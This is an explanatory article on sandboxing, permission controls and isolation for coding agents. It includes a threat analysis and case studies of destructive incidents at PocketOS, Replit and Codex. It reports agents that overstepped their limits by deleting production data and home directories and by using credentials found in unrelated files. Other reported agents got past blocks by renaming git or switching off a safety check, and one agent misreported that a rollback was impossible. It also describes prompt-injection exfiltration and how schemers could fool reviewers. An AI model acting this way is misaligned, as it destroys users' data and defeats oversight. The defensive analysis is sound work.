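# Sandboxing, permission modes and execution isolation for coding agents

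## How a coding agent runs commands, and where limits can be placed

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands in a loop until it finishes a task. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. A developer describes a problem in ordinary language, and the agent searches the code, changes it and tests the result. Unless something restricts them, the agent's commands have the same rights as the developer who started it. A mistaken command can delete anything the developer could delete, and a command prompted by instructions hidden in a web page or file can send out anything the developer could read. Sandboxing, permission modes and execution isolation are the main controls that limit this damage. Some controls stop a command before it starts, and others restrict it while it runs. Limits can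 also be placed in the systems the command acts on, such as a database or a code-hosting server.

### From a request to a running process

The harness is the program around the model. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The model produces only text, and Willison's *How coding agents work* explains how the harness acts on it. The harness opens the conversation with instructions that list the available tools and the format for requesting one. To use a tool, the model ends its turn with a request in that format, known as a tool call. The harness finds the request in the text, carries it out and puts the result into the next message to the model. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that with OpenAI's hosted tools, too, the model "only proposes a tool call" and cannot execute it. Any check on a command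 before it starts must therefore happen between the tool call and its execution.

Suppose a developer maintains a web shop written in JavaScript. One of its tests (small programs that check whether the main program works) fails because the shop miscalculates delivery dates. The developer starts a coding agent in the project directory, called the workspace, and asks it to fix the failing test. The agent installs a package, in this case a date library that someone else wrote, edits a source file to use the library, and runs the tests. Then it pushes a branch, which means it uploads its changes to the company's code-hosting server as a separate line of work for colleagues to review.

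The test run is a good tool call to follow from start to finish. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the loop for Codex, and other harnesses work in much the same way:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the tool list, a description of the machine, the conversation so far and the developer's request, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. Here it returns a call to the shell tool containing the command `npm test` and the directory to run it in.
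3. The harness decides whether the call may proceed. *From Translation to Superset* (2026) describes three stages for each call in a harness of the Codex type.
4. The harness starts the command, and the command starts whatever other programs it needs.
5. The harness collects the output, appends it to the prompt and queries the model again.

*From Translation to Superset* (2026) lists the stages as a check against stored policy, approval by the user or an automated reviewer, and execution inside a sandbox. Bolin notes that a single developer request can lead to hundreds of passes through the loop. Any control that needs a person's attention at step 3 may therefore need it hundreds of times.

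Step 4 usually involves a shell, a program such as Bash or zsh that reads a line of text and starts the programs named in it. A shell is also a small programming language, so one line can start several programs, feed the output of one into another, write results to a file or fill in parts of the command from elsewhere. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) examined eight production coding agents, and all eight handed the approved command text to a system shell. The harness thus makes its decision by reading the command text, which a different program then interprets and runs.

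### What the process inherits

A process is a running copy of a program. Each process belongs to a user account, which determines its rights, and each file has a record of which accounts may read or change it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the process's account against that record. It also controls the disk, the memory and the network hardware. An ordinary process can calculate in its own memory, but to open a file, start another program or connect to a server, it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel either carries out the request or returns an error. This makes the kernel a good place for a limit, because the programs a command starts must use system calls to reach a file or a server, however the command is worded.

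When one process starts another, the new one normally runs under the same user account and receives a copy of the same environment variables, which are named values that hold settings and often secret keys. So when the harness starts a shell, the shell starts `npm`, and `npm` starts the test runner, each of them has the developer's rights. The test runner can read the other projects on the disk and the credentials stored in the home directory, such as the keys for the code-hosting server or a cloud account. It can also reach every network address that the developer's machine can reach, including internal company systems.

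Operating systems mainly isolate user accounts from each other, and do much less to isolate programs that the same user starts. This was tolerable while the user chose each program, but a coding agent starts with all of the user's access and then takes in text from strangers. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* presents this broad access as a feature: the agent can help with anything the user can do from the command line. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) treats it as an inversion of an older rule. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that a program should have only the privileges its job requires, and that "the default situation is lack of access".

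### Where a limit can act

Before a command runs, the harness can ask the user to approve it, compare it with an allow rule (a stored pattern whose matches run without a prompt), or pass it to an automated reviewer, a separate model call that approves or blocks the action. The permission mode determines which of these checks apply to which calls. A person or an automated reviewer can consider the purpose of the task and refuse a command that is technically permissible but plainly wrong. But all three checks are based on the proposed action, and running it can have effects that the proposal doesn't show.

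**During execution**, the limit applies to what the process does. An operating-system sandbox has the kernel refuse certain system calls, such as writes outside the workspace. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files and network while sharing the host's kernel, and a virtual machine runs a separate kernel. A network proxy relays outgoing traffic and forwards only what its rules permit. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) compares the information available before and during execution. For a file read, a check before execution has the path the model wrote, while the sandbox has the path it resolves to. For a shell command, the earlier check has the command string, while the sandbox has the actual boundary of files and network. The sandbox does not take purpose into account, so if the agent may write to the workspace, it permits both a bug fix and the deletion of every source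 file there.

**At the target**, the system that receives a request applies its own limits. A server can reject an upload because the credential allows only reading, and a database can have delete protection. A backup makes damage reversible but doesn't prevent it. These limits don't depend on the developer's machine, so they still hold if the harness misreads a command or a process breaks out of its sandbox.

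The controls during execution work together with those before it. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for Codex, describes the sandbox as the technical boundary and the approval policy as the setting that determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing it. By default, when Codex runs locally, routine commands run inside the boundary without a prompt, and a command that needs to go beyond it triggers an escalation request. The choice of boundary therefore also determines how many prompts the developer gets.

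Products differ widely in which limits they have. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses in versions from July 2026. Codex and Gemini CLI had operating-system sandboxes, and Claude Code offered one as an option. Mistral Vibe relied on rules, user-written checks and prompts. Pi, a deliberately small open-source harness, ran its built-in tools unconditionally with the user's permissions. The reason given in its documentation is that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That concern is reasonable, but it supports putting the whole harness inside a container rather than running it with no boundary.

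A sandbox may cover only some of an agent's tools, so each tool has to be checked separately. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the built-in sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes but not the built-in tool for reading files, which only the permission rules restrict. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox likewise applies to its own shell tool, while tools from MCP servers (add-on programs that connect an agent to other services) have to enforce their own limits.

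### Instructions and enforced limits

To keep the agent from pushing code, a developer can write "never push without asking" in the project's instruction file, which Claude Code reads from `CLAUDE.md`. This instruction becomes part of the prompt and usually has an effect, but the model may lose track of it in a long session, treat the case as an exception, or follow a contrary instruction planted in a file. The developer can instead store a deny rule for `git push`. The harness then checks each proposed command against the rule and blocks any match, regardless of the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

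Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe the general approach as moving constraints out of prompts and into rules that the harness enforces. An agent can use both. Codex, for example, also describes its sandbox in the prompt, so that the model knows which directories it can write to and when to request permission. This presumably prevents many failed attempts, but the sandbox would enforce the restriction even if the model never read the description.

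An enforced limit can still be weak. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) presents an add-on for Pi that checks each shell command against stored patterns and, in its demonstration version, blocks the two standard commands for deleting files and directories. The paper acknowledges that a determined agent could get around the add-on by making system calls without the shell tool. An agent can also bypass it without trying to, because any script can delete a file through the same system call, and the command that starts the script need not mention deletion. Anthropic similarly warns that in Claude Code, a rule against reading a certain file does not stop a Python or Node script that opens the file itself, and that a rule denying a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program". It refers users to the sandbox for such a boundary. Both the rule and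 the sandbox are outside the model's control, but the rule acts on the text of a command, while the sandbox acts on the resulting access to files and network.

### The limits that each step of the example meets

The four steps of the web-shop task meet different limits, and no single control covers them all.

| Step | Before execution | During execution | At the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a package | Prompt, allow rule or reviewer for the install command | File limits on the installer; network limit on the download | Little: a public package needs no credential |
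| Edit a source file | File rules of the harness; a prompt in cautious modes | A sandbox in some products; a container or virtual machine if the whole harness runs inside it | Version history or a backup restores the old text |
| Run the tests | Prompt, allow rule or reviewer for the test command | File and network limits on the test runner and all its child processes | Rights of any credential that the tests use |
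| Push a branch | Prompt, rule or reviewer for the push command | Network limit on the code-hosting server; access to the stored key | Rights of the key; protection of the main branch |

Installing the package brings in outside code, including scripts that the package manager may run during installation with the user's rights, depending on its version and settings. A person who approves the install command sees the package's name but rarely its contents. If the sandbox blocks the network, the download fails, and the agent may then ask to run the installation outside the sandbox. If the developer agrees, any installation scripts also run outside the sandbox. Allowing network access only to the package registry avoids this by letting the installation run inside the sandbox.

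An agent may edit a file without using a shell, because many harnesses have their own tool for changing files. The edit changes only the file's text until something runs the file. In Claude Code, the user can approve file changes for the rest of the session, while a "don't ask again" answer to a shell command usually also applies to future sessions in the same repository.

The command `npm test` stays the same, but it runs whatever code the project currently contains, including files the agent has just edited and libraries it has just installed. An allow rule for `npm test` therefore approves code that did not exist when the developer saved the rule. Checks on the command text are of little use here, so protection depends mainly on limits enforced during execution. OpenAI states that test runners and package managers started by Codex inherit its sandbox, and Anthropic's sandbox also extends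 to child processes.

A push sends the agent's work off the machine. A network limit that allows access to the code-hosting server allows pushes to any branch, and to other repositories on the same server. Claude Code lets a developer store a rule that forces a prompt for `git push` even when other sandboxed commands run without one, although the rule recognizes only the usual forms of the command. The last check is on the server. If the agent's key can write only to this repository and the server rejects direct changes to the main branch, the most damage a bad push can do to the code there is to add or damage a side branch.

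## Accidents, injected instructions and misaligned models as threats

Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* names four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behavior, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. For example, an agent might push to the wrong branch because it stretched a vague request, believed the branch was its own, followed instructions hidden in a library's documentation, or had aims of its own. The command can be identical in all four cases, and Anthropic's answer to each is to block it. But the cause affects how easily a check can recognize the command, and what the agent or an attacker tries next if the command is blocked.

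### Four reasons for a dangerous action

An overeager action is meant to help with the task but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only local branches. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

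*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats accidental damage by coding agents as a failure of authorization rather than capability. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it and can do damage even when it finishes the task. In the paper's opening example, four agents received the same request to tidy up, and three destroyed an old settings file of the kind that often holds secrets.

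*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) measures how often coding agents act overeagerly. The study cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a second model take over as the user, steering each run toward one of three tempting situations. Testing three agent models produced 900 runs. In one situation, the server rejects the agent's key, and a colleague's valid key is in a nearby file. The models took the colleague's key in 1% to 6% of runs. Across all three situations, the rates ranged from 1% to 94%, and the situation mattered more than the model. About 70% of runs got the lowest possible score for overeagerness, so the harm is concentrated in a minority of runs.

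In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by taking a shared database for a test copy. In the closest case in Anthropic's published log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a cluster of shared computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorized the agent to cancel their own job, but the one it picked could have been someone else's.

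The published log examples include no prompt injection, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes one that an outside party reported in Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's online service. The agent followed the instructions, read the user's other files and uploaded them to the attacker's account.

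Users can also pass on planted instructions without knowing it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step that sent out cloud credentials. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's request would find no mismatch, because the user had pasted in the prompt.

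A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice, so its log has no example. The closest cases it reports are models that "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task, which better fits the definition of overeagerness. Lim and Neo likewise say that scheming and sabotage serve goals that diverge from the user's, while an overeager model is still trying to achieve what the user wants. Because the distinction depends on motive, a record of commands alone may not show whether a model was misaligned or overeager.

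### Why a partial filter stops accidents better than attacks

Accidental commands aren't designed to evade checks, so a filter that catches most of the dangerous ones prevents roughly that share of accidents. Suppose a company's agents attempt twelve damaging actions a year. A reviewer that misses 17% of them, the rate Anthropic reports for real overeager actions, would let about two through. That is a large improvement, and backups may undo the damage from the remaining two.

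Unlike mistaken agents, overeager agents look for ways around an obstacle. Anthropic's log includes an agent that met a login error and began searching settings files for other keys, and another that repeated a failed deployment with the safety check switched off. Lim and Neo cite a system card in which Claude Mythos 5 got past a block on git, the version-control program, by calling it under another name. In their own tests, an explicit prohibition in the project's instruction file stopped two of the three models from bypassing a file's write protection, but not Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An overeager agent is still trying to finish the task, though, so it has no reason to look for a gap if it can find a permitted route or ask.

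An attacker who injects instructions chooses which command to suggest and how to present it, and can practise on their own copy of the product first. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A filter that stops 99% of attempts therefore has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security because an attacker will find the remaining 1%.

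Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaking (talking a model out of its own rules), adapting their methods to each one. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Willison (2025) summarizes the paper in *New prompt injection papers*.

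The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which covers the permission mode in which an automated reviewer replaces most prompts. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This result is good but not conclusive. The testers had optimized the attacks against an older model, not the systems under test. The latest Claude models also resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks with permission checks bypassed, so the reviewer could have added little protection. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and ten repeats of one scenario are not independent. Willison responded that he would like to see more independent confirmation,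 and that he would rather keep harmful data and tools out of the agent's reach.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

If no filter can reliably catch planted instructions, the alternative is to restrict the agent's access so that following them does little harm. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A model receives its user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the page's. An attacker who can get text into that sequence can instruct the model to send the private data to an address the attacker chooses. Willison recommends removing one of the three capabilities and considers external communication generally the easiest to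 remove.

The web-shop agent has all three: the developer's files and keys, a stranger's documentation for the date library, and the developer's network access. Willison describes a closely matching attack that he doubts auto mode could stop. A package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a helper program before it runs the tests, and the helper sends out everything it can read. To a reviewer, running the helper looks like normal preparation for a test run.

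Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule and widens it. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as human approval. "Change state" includes deleting a database as well as sending an email, so the rule also covers injection attacks that steal no data.

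Applied literally, the rule requires the developer to give up A or B or else supervise the agent, because editing a file already changes state. Giving up A means using only vetted packages, which rules out the unfamiliar date library. Meta's example of an internal coding agent similarly filters its data sources by author. To give up B, the developer can run the agent in a container with made-up customer data and no keys, and push the branch personally, though the shop's source code may itself be private. Meta also allows the agent's access to change partway through, so the agent could choose and download the library without access to private data, then lose its network connection before gaining that access.

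An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. Willison later objected in a post that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm even without access to private data. Text in the date library could lead the agent to delete the shop's source files, or to add a security hole to the delivery code that the developer then publishes.

Neither model offers much protection against accidents. Suppose the developer asks the agent to delete old test orders from a database, and the agent reads only the company's own files and has no connection to the outside. Two parts of the trifecta are missing, and the Rule of Two permits B and C together without supervision. The agent can still mistake the live database for the test copy and delete every customer's order. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems that the rule does not solve.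 A credential that can't delete anything in the live database would have prevented the loss, and a backup would have made it reversible.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

A sandbox can remove two parts of the trifecta by restricting which files a process can use and which servers it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that each restriction fails without the other. If only file access is restricted, a hijacked agent can send out any secret it can still read, such as the keys used to log in to other machines. If only network access is restricted, the agent can escape the sandbox and regain the network by changing files outside the workspace, such as a startup script that the developer's terminal later runs without restrictions.

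The argument also covers hostile code that works without influencing the model, such as a malicious installation script in the date library. File and network limits apply to a process regardless of what caused the harmful behavior. Anthropic points out that every outside resource carries the risk of both malicious code and planted text, and that the usual audits of a package's source and signatures address only the malicious code.

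File and network limits depend less on each other when the threat is an accident. A file limit prevents an agent from deleting the developer's other projects even if network access is unrestricted, and a network limit prevents it from reaching the live database even if it can write anywhere on the disk.

Anthropic's 2025 post overstates the protection sandboxing gives when it claims that even a successful injection is "fully isolated". In the Cowork case a few months later, the file and network limits both worked as designed. The agent read only the folder the user had shared and contacted only an approved server, but that server accepted uploads to any account, including an attacker's. These limits reduce what an attacker can take and where it can be sent, but they don't stop an agent from sending data it is allowed to read to a server it is allowed to contact.

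### What vendors exclude from their claims

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They don't expect this class of system to provide deterministic guarantees that a given action will never get through, and their testers found cases in which the reviewer could be misled. They also write that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. Such a model could write an escalation request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed.

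Anthropic tuned its reviewer to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of those, but it expects the reviewer to block dangerous actions whatever their cause. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so a misaligned model can't use those explanations to get an action approved. The reviewer would still pass a model whose actions all looked harmless. Both companies describe monitoring the model's written reasoning as a complement. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

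The table rates the main kinds of limit against each of the four threats. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence and arguments above, and they assume each limit is configured sensibly.

| Threat | Check before execution | File limits | Network limits | Narrow credentials and backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager action | Partial: the action looks like useful work, and the agent may try another route | Strong outside the workspace; weak inside it, where the agent may write | Partial: they stop improvised uploads, but not misuse of approved servers | Strong: a narrow key limits the overreach, and a backup restores deletions |
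| Honest mistake | Partial: the reviewer may share the agent's wrong belief about the target | Strong for local files; no help with a remote database | Strong if the live system is unreachable; none if the task needs it | Strong: a key for the test system fails on the live one, whatever the agent believes |
| Prompt injection | Partial: an attacker can reword the request until it passes | Strong for secrets out of reach; weak for private files in the workspace | Strong against unknown servers; weak if an approved one accepts uploads | Partial: a stolen key opens less, but no backup recalls leaked data |
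| Misaligned model | Weak: the model can choose actions that look harmless | Partial: they hold whatever the motive, but the model can write harmful code in the workspace | Partial: they close direct routes out, but harmful code can leave in an approved push | Partial: a protected main branch forces a review, which subtle code may survive |

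## Destructive incidents and the limit missing in each

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database (the live one that customers use) of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. This is the best documented public accident involving a coding agent, because both the company's founder and its hosting provider published accounts. For most of the others, the main evidence is a post by the user who lost the data. The agents were doing different things, but each could write to live data that its task didn't require it to change.

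### PocketOS

Most press reports of the incident are based on *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X the next day. The agent, built into the code editor Cursor, was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, it hit a credential mismatch, apparently a key or password that the system didn't accept. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a cloud disk, at PocketOS's hosting provider Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

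To do this, the agent needed an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April. On Saturday, customers came to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

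More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered it. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in contact, according to Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full". Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover recent months' data, which matches Crane's first post but not the outcome. The incident therefore caused about two days of disruption and the work of repairing records, rather than the loss of three months of bookings.

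Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data center, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. The agent's request had also made the customer's own backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane couldn't restore anything recent himself and had to wait for Railway's staff.

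The same recovery may not work for other deletions. A customer who had deleted tables inside a running database asked on Railway's support forum for the help PocketOS had received, in a thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Someone replied that the two cases were very different because the agent at PocketOS had deleted the whole volume, which happened at the level of Railway's infrastructure.

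Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by action, environment or resource, so every token had full rights. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that already existed, including a token for a single project that a customer could restrict to one environment, such as staging. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. If Crane never saw the narrower options, that would explain the disagreement, but his claim that they didn't exist would still be wrong.

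Press accounts also disagree about whether PocketOS gave the agent access to production. The Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer did. The Australian Computer Society's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane's reply to the same criticism, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Nobody handed the token to the agent, but the agent's commands could read files with the developer's permissions, so storing the token where they could read it had the same effect.

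A token restricted to staging would have stopped the deletion. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the request would affect only staging, and with such a token Railway would have refused the request when that guess turned out to be wrong. The other limits would have been less certain:

- A file limit would have hidden the token only if the file lay outside the directories the agent could read, and Crane doesn't say where it was.
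- A network limit that allowed Railway's server for the staging work would also have allowed the deletion, because both kinds of request go to the same place.
- An approval prompt would have shown a request with a volume's identifier in it, and the developer would have had to recognize that identifier as production. Crane doesn't say which permission mode Cursor was in or whether it showed a prompt.

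Railway already had a control that would have made the deletion easy to reverse. When a customer deleted a volume in the web dashboard, Railway kept the data for 48 hours, but the older API route that the agent used deleted the data immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to all deletions through the API.

The PocketOS case closely resembles Lim and Neo's test with a colleague's key. Even at the low rates they measured, a developer who runs hundreds of sessions could expect that in some of them the agent would use a key it was never meant to have, and the damage would depend on what that key allows.

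### Replit

In July 2025, the agent of Replit, an online service for building and hosting apps, deleted Jason Lemkin's production database. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, had been "vibe coding" for nine days, describing what he wanted and leaving most of the code to the agent. He was building a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company description quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog. SaaStr says the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

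Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", a period in which nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent afterwards told Lemkin that it had run commands without authorization and had panicked when its queries came back empty. Fortune doesn't give the commands. The freeze was only an instruction from Lemkin, and nothing prevented the agent from changing the database.

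The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. LatestLY quotes a later post in which he said the rollback did work. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data manually, whereas Fast Company credits Replit. SaaStr describes the false answer as an attempt to conceal the deletion. TechTarget reports a more ordinary explanation from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who said the agent lacked access to the proper internal documentation. An agent that didn't know how rollback worked could easily have given the wrong answer without intending to mislead.

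Masad described the event as an agent in development deleting data from production. The missing limit was a separate development database, which would have confined the damage from the same commands to development data. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically within days. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database and the published app normally uses a production database. Masad also announced a mode for planning and discussion only, so that a user who wants no changes can choose a setting instead of relying on an instruction to the agent.

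### Deletions on the developer's own machine

A hosting company can delay a deletion or ask for confirmation, but an operating system normally deletes a file as soon as a process with the right permissions requests it. Deletion from a shell also usually bypasses the recycle bin. Several agents have destroyed local files this way.

In a July 2026 statement reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux confirmed the cause of "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex. Most commonly, the user had enabled full access, with neither a sandbox nor the automated reviewer. The model then tried to create a temporary directory by changing HOME, the environment variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, and mistakenly deleted the real home directory, which usually holds a user's documents, projects and keys. The statement doesn't give the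 original tasks or how much data was lost or recovered. A sandbox that allowed writes only in the workspace and a directory for temporary files would have blocked the deletion.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar mistake. Sebastien Guillemot, annoyed that agents left files in the system's temporary directory, asked Claude to write a script that would give each agent its own folder there and remove it afterwards. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete protected locations, including the home directory, and the script correctly identified them as dangerous. But the clean-up step at the end reused a variable name from the test. That variable held the location of the home directory, so the clean-up deleted the directory.

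Guillemot stopped the process too late and had no daily backup, but he recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other sources. Anthropic's harness had switched to a less capable model during the work because it classified the script as risky. Tom's Hardware speculates that the switch contributed, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with the stronger model. Testing the deletion code in a container that held no real home directory would have reliably protected his files.

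In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* and Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* give the most detailed accounts. The developer had asked for eleven repairs to software for analyzing past stock-option prices, and had told the agent to work on copies, not the originals. Ten repairs went smoothly, but the eleventh required a fresh test copy of the project, so the agent wrote a script to remove the old one.

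The old copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, Windows folders that lead to other folders, in this case in the live project. According to Centrum.cz, the script was designed not to follow symbolic links, which serve a similar purpose, but its check didn't recognize junctions. It followed them and deleted the live files too, 55,550 files in total.

The problem would have been hard to catch by checking the command beforehand, because the agent asked to delete a test copy that the developer wanted to replace. It became visible only when the script followed the junctions out of the copy. A file limit that made the live project read-only during the job would have stopped the script at that point, but a sandbox that treated the entire project as a writable workspace would not have.

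The script also destroyed most of the project's Git repository, the local store of earlier versions. Commenters on Reddit told the developer that he should have kept a copy on a remote server such as GitHub. That is sound advice, but a remote copy would probably have saved only a minority of the files. Git's surviving index, the list of files it tracks, contained 7,221 paths, about 15% of the number lost. The rest could have been restored only from a full backup or copies stored elsewhere. Claude Code's built-in undo would not have helped either. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* explains, based on Anthropic's documentation, that the feature covers changes made with the agent's own editing tools but not deletions by shell commands.

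In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports losing about 240 GB from a downloads folder and other folders on a second drive. The user had asked Codex to move some downloaded source code to that drive to save space. The task required writing outside the original project, but write access to a single new folder would have been enough. It is unclear from the post alone which command caused the loss.

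### How far the accounts can be trusted

British, Czech and Turkish outlets reported that 48,218 files had been deleted, but all of them retold one Reddit post that is no longer online, so their agreement on the numbers doesn't independently confirm them. The account is technically plausible and unusually detailed, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* appropriately puts "allegedly" in its headline.

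The PocketOS evidence is better because Railway confirmed the deletion request, the token's rights and the recovery. It could check these in its own systems, but not the agent's reasons. Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated, but this explanation presumably comes from Crane. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so the account of what happened inside Cursor depends on Crane alone. Crane and Railway each had an interest in blaming the other's choices, and Railway used its reply to promote its own safety features.

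Short retellings also introduce errors. Leib describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, but it belongs to Anysphere. Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* gives one sentence to an outage at Amazon Web Services in which Kiro, the company's in-house coding tool, supposedly deleted an entire coding environment. Amazon has disputed that Kiro was the cause. The sentence doesn't describe the tool's permissions, so readers can't tell which limit was missing.

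The agents' "confessions" are weak evidence of cause. When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the model writes a plausible explanation from the text of the conversation, not from a record of how it chose the command, and an angry question makes an admission of fault more likely. Landymore warns that Crane's account is not wholly reliable because it relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis. For example, the PocketOS agent said it had violated a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted was about destructive *git* commands, which don't include deleting a cloud volume.

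Lemkin reached a similar conclusion about Replit's agent. He told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's statement that it had deleted the database. A log of the agent's commands and its permissions at the time would be far better evidence than its own explanation.

These reports are not enough to estimate how often agents destroy data, because neither the users nor the vendors give the number of sessions in which an agent could have done so. Sottiaux's "handful" could be a large share of unsandboxed Codex sessions or a tiny one. Dramatic losses also get more attention than deletions a developer quickly reverses, and a widely used product will generate more reports even if it is no more dangerous. The cases can show how a loss happens and what would have interrupted it, but they are not a basis for ranking the products by safety.

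### What the cases have in common

In each incident, the developer or agent relied on some barrier between the work and the live data. The table compares that barrier with what the agent could reach. The last column is a judgment based on the accounts above.

| Case | Barrier relied on | What the agent could reach | What made recovery possible | Limit that would have stopped the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
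| PocketOS | A separate staging environment and written rules | The production volume, through a token with full account rights | Railway's off-site copies | A token restricted to staging |
| Replit | An instruction to freeze all changes | The production database, from the development environment | Replit's rollback | A separate database for the agent |
| Codex home directories | A changed setting for the temporary directory | The user's whole home directory | Not stated | A sandbox with writes limited to the workspace and temporary files |
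| Guillemot's script | A safety check that the script itself performed | The user's whole home directory | Git data, session logs and other remnants | A container without the real home directory |
| The 48,218 files | An instruction to leave originals alone, and a link check in the script | The live project, through junctions in the test copy | No recovery reported | Read-only access to the live project |

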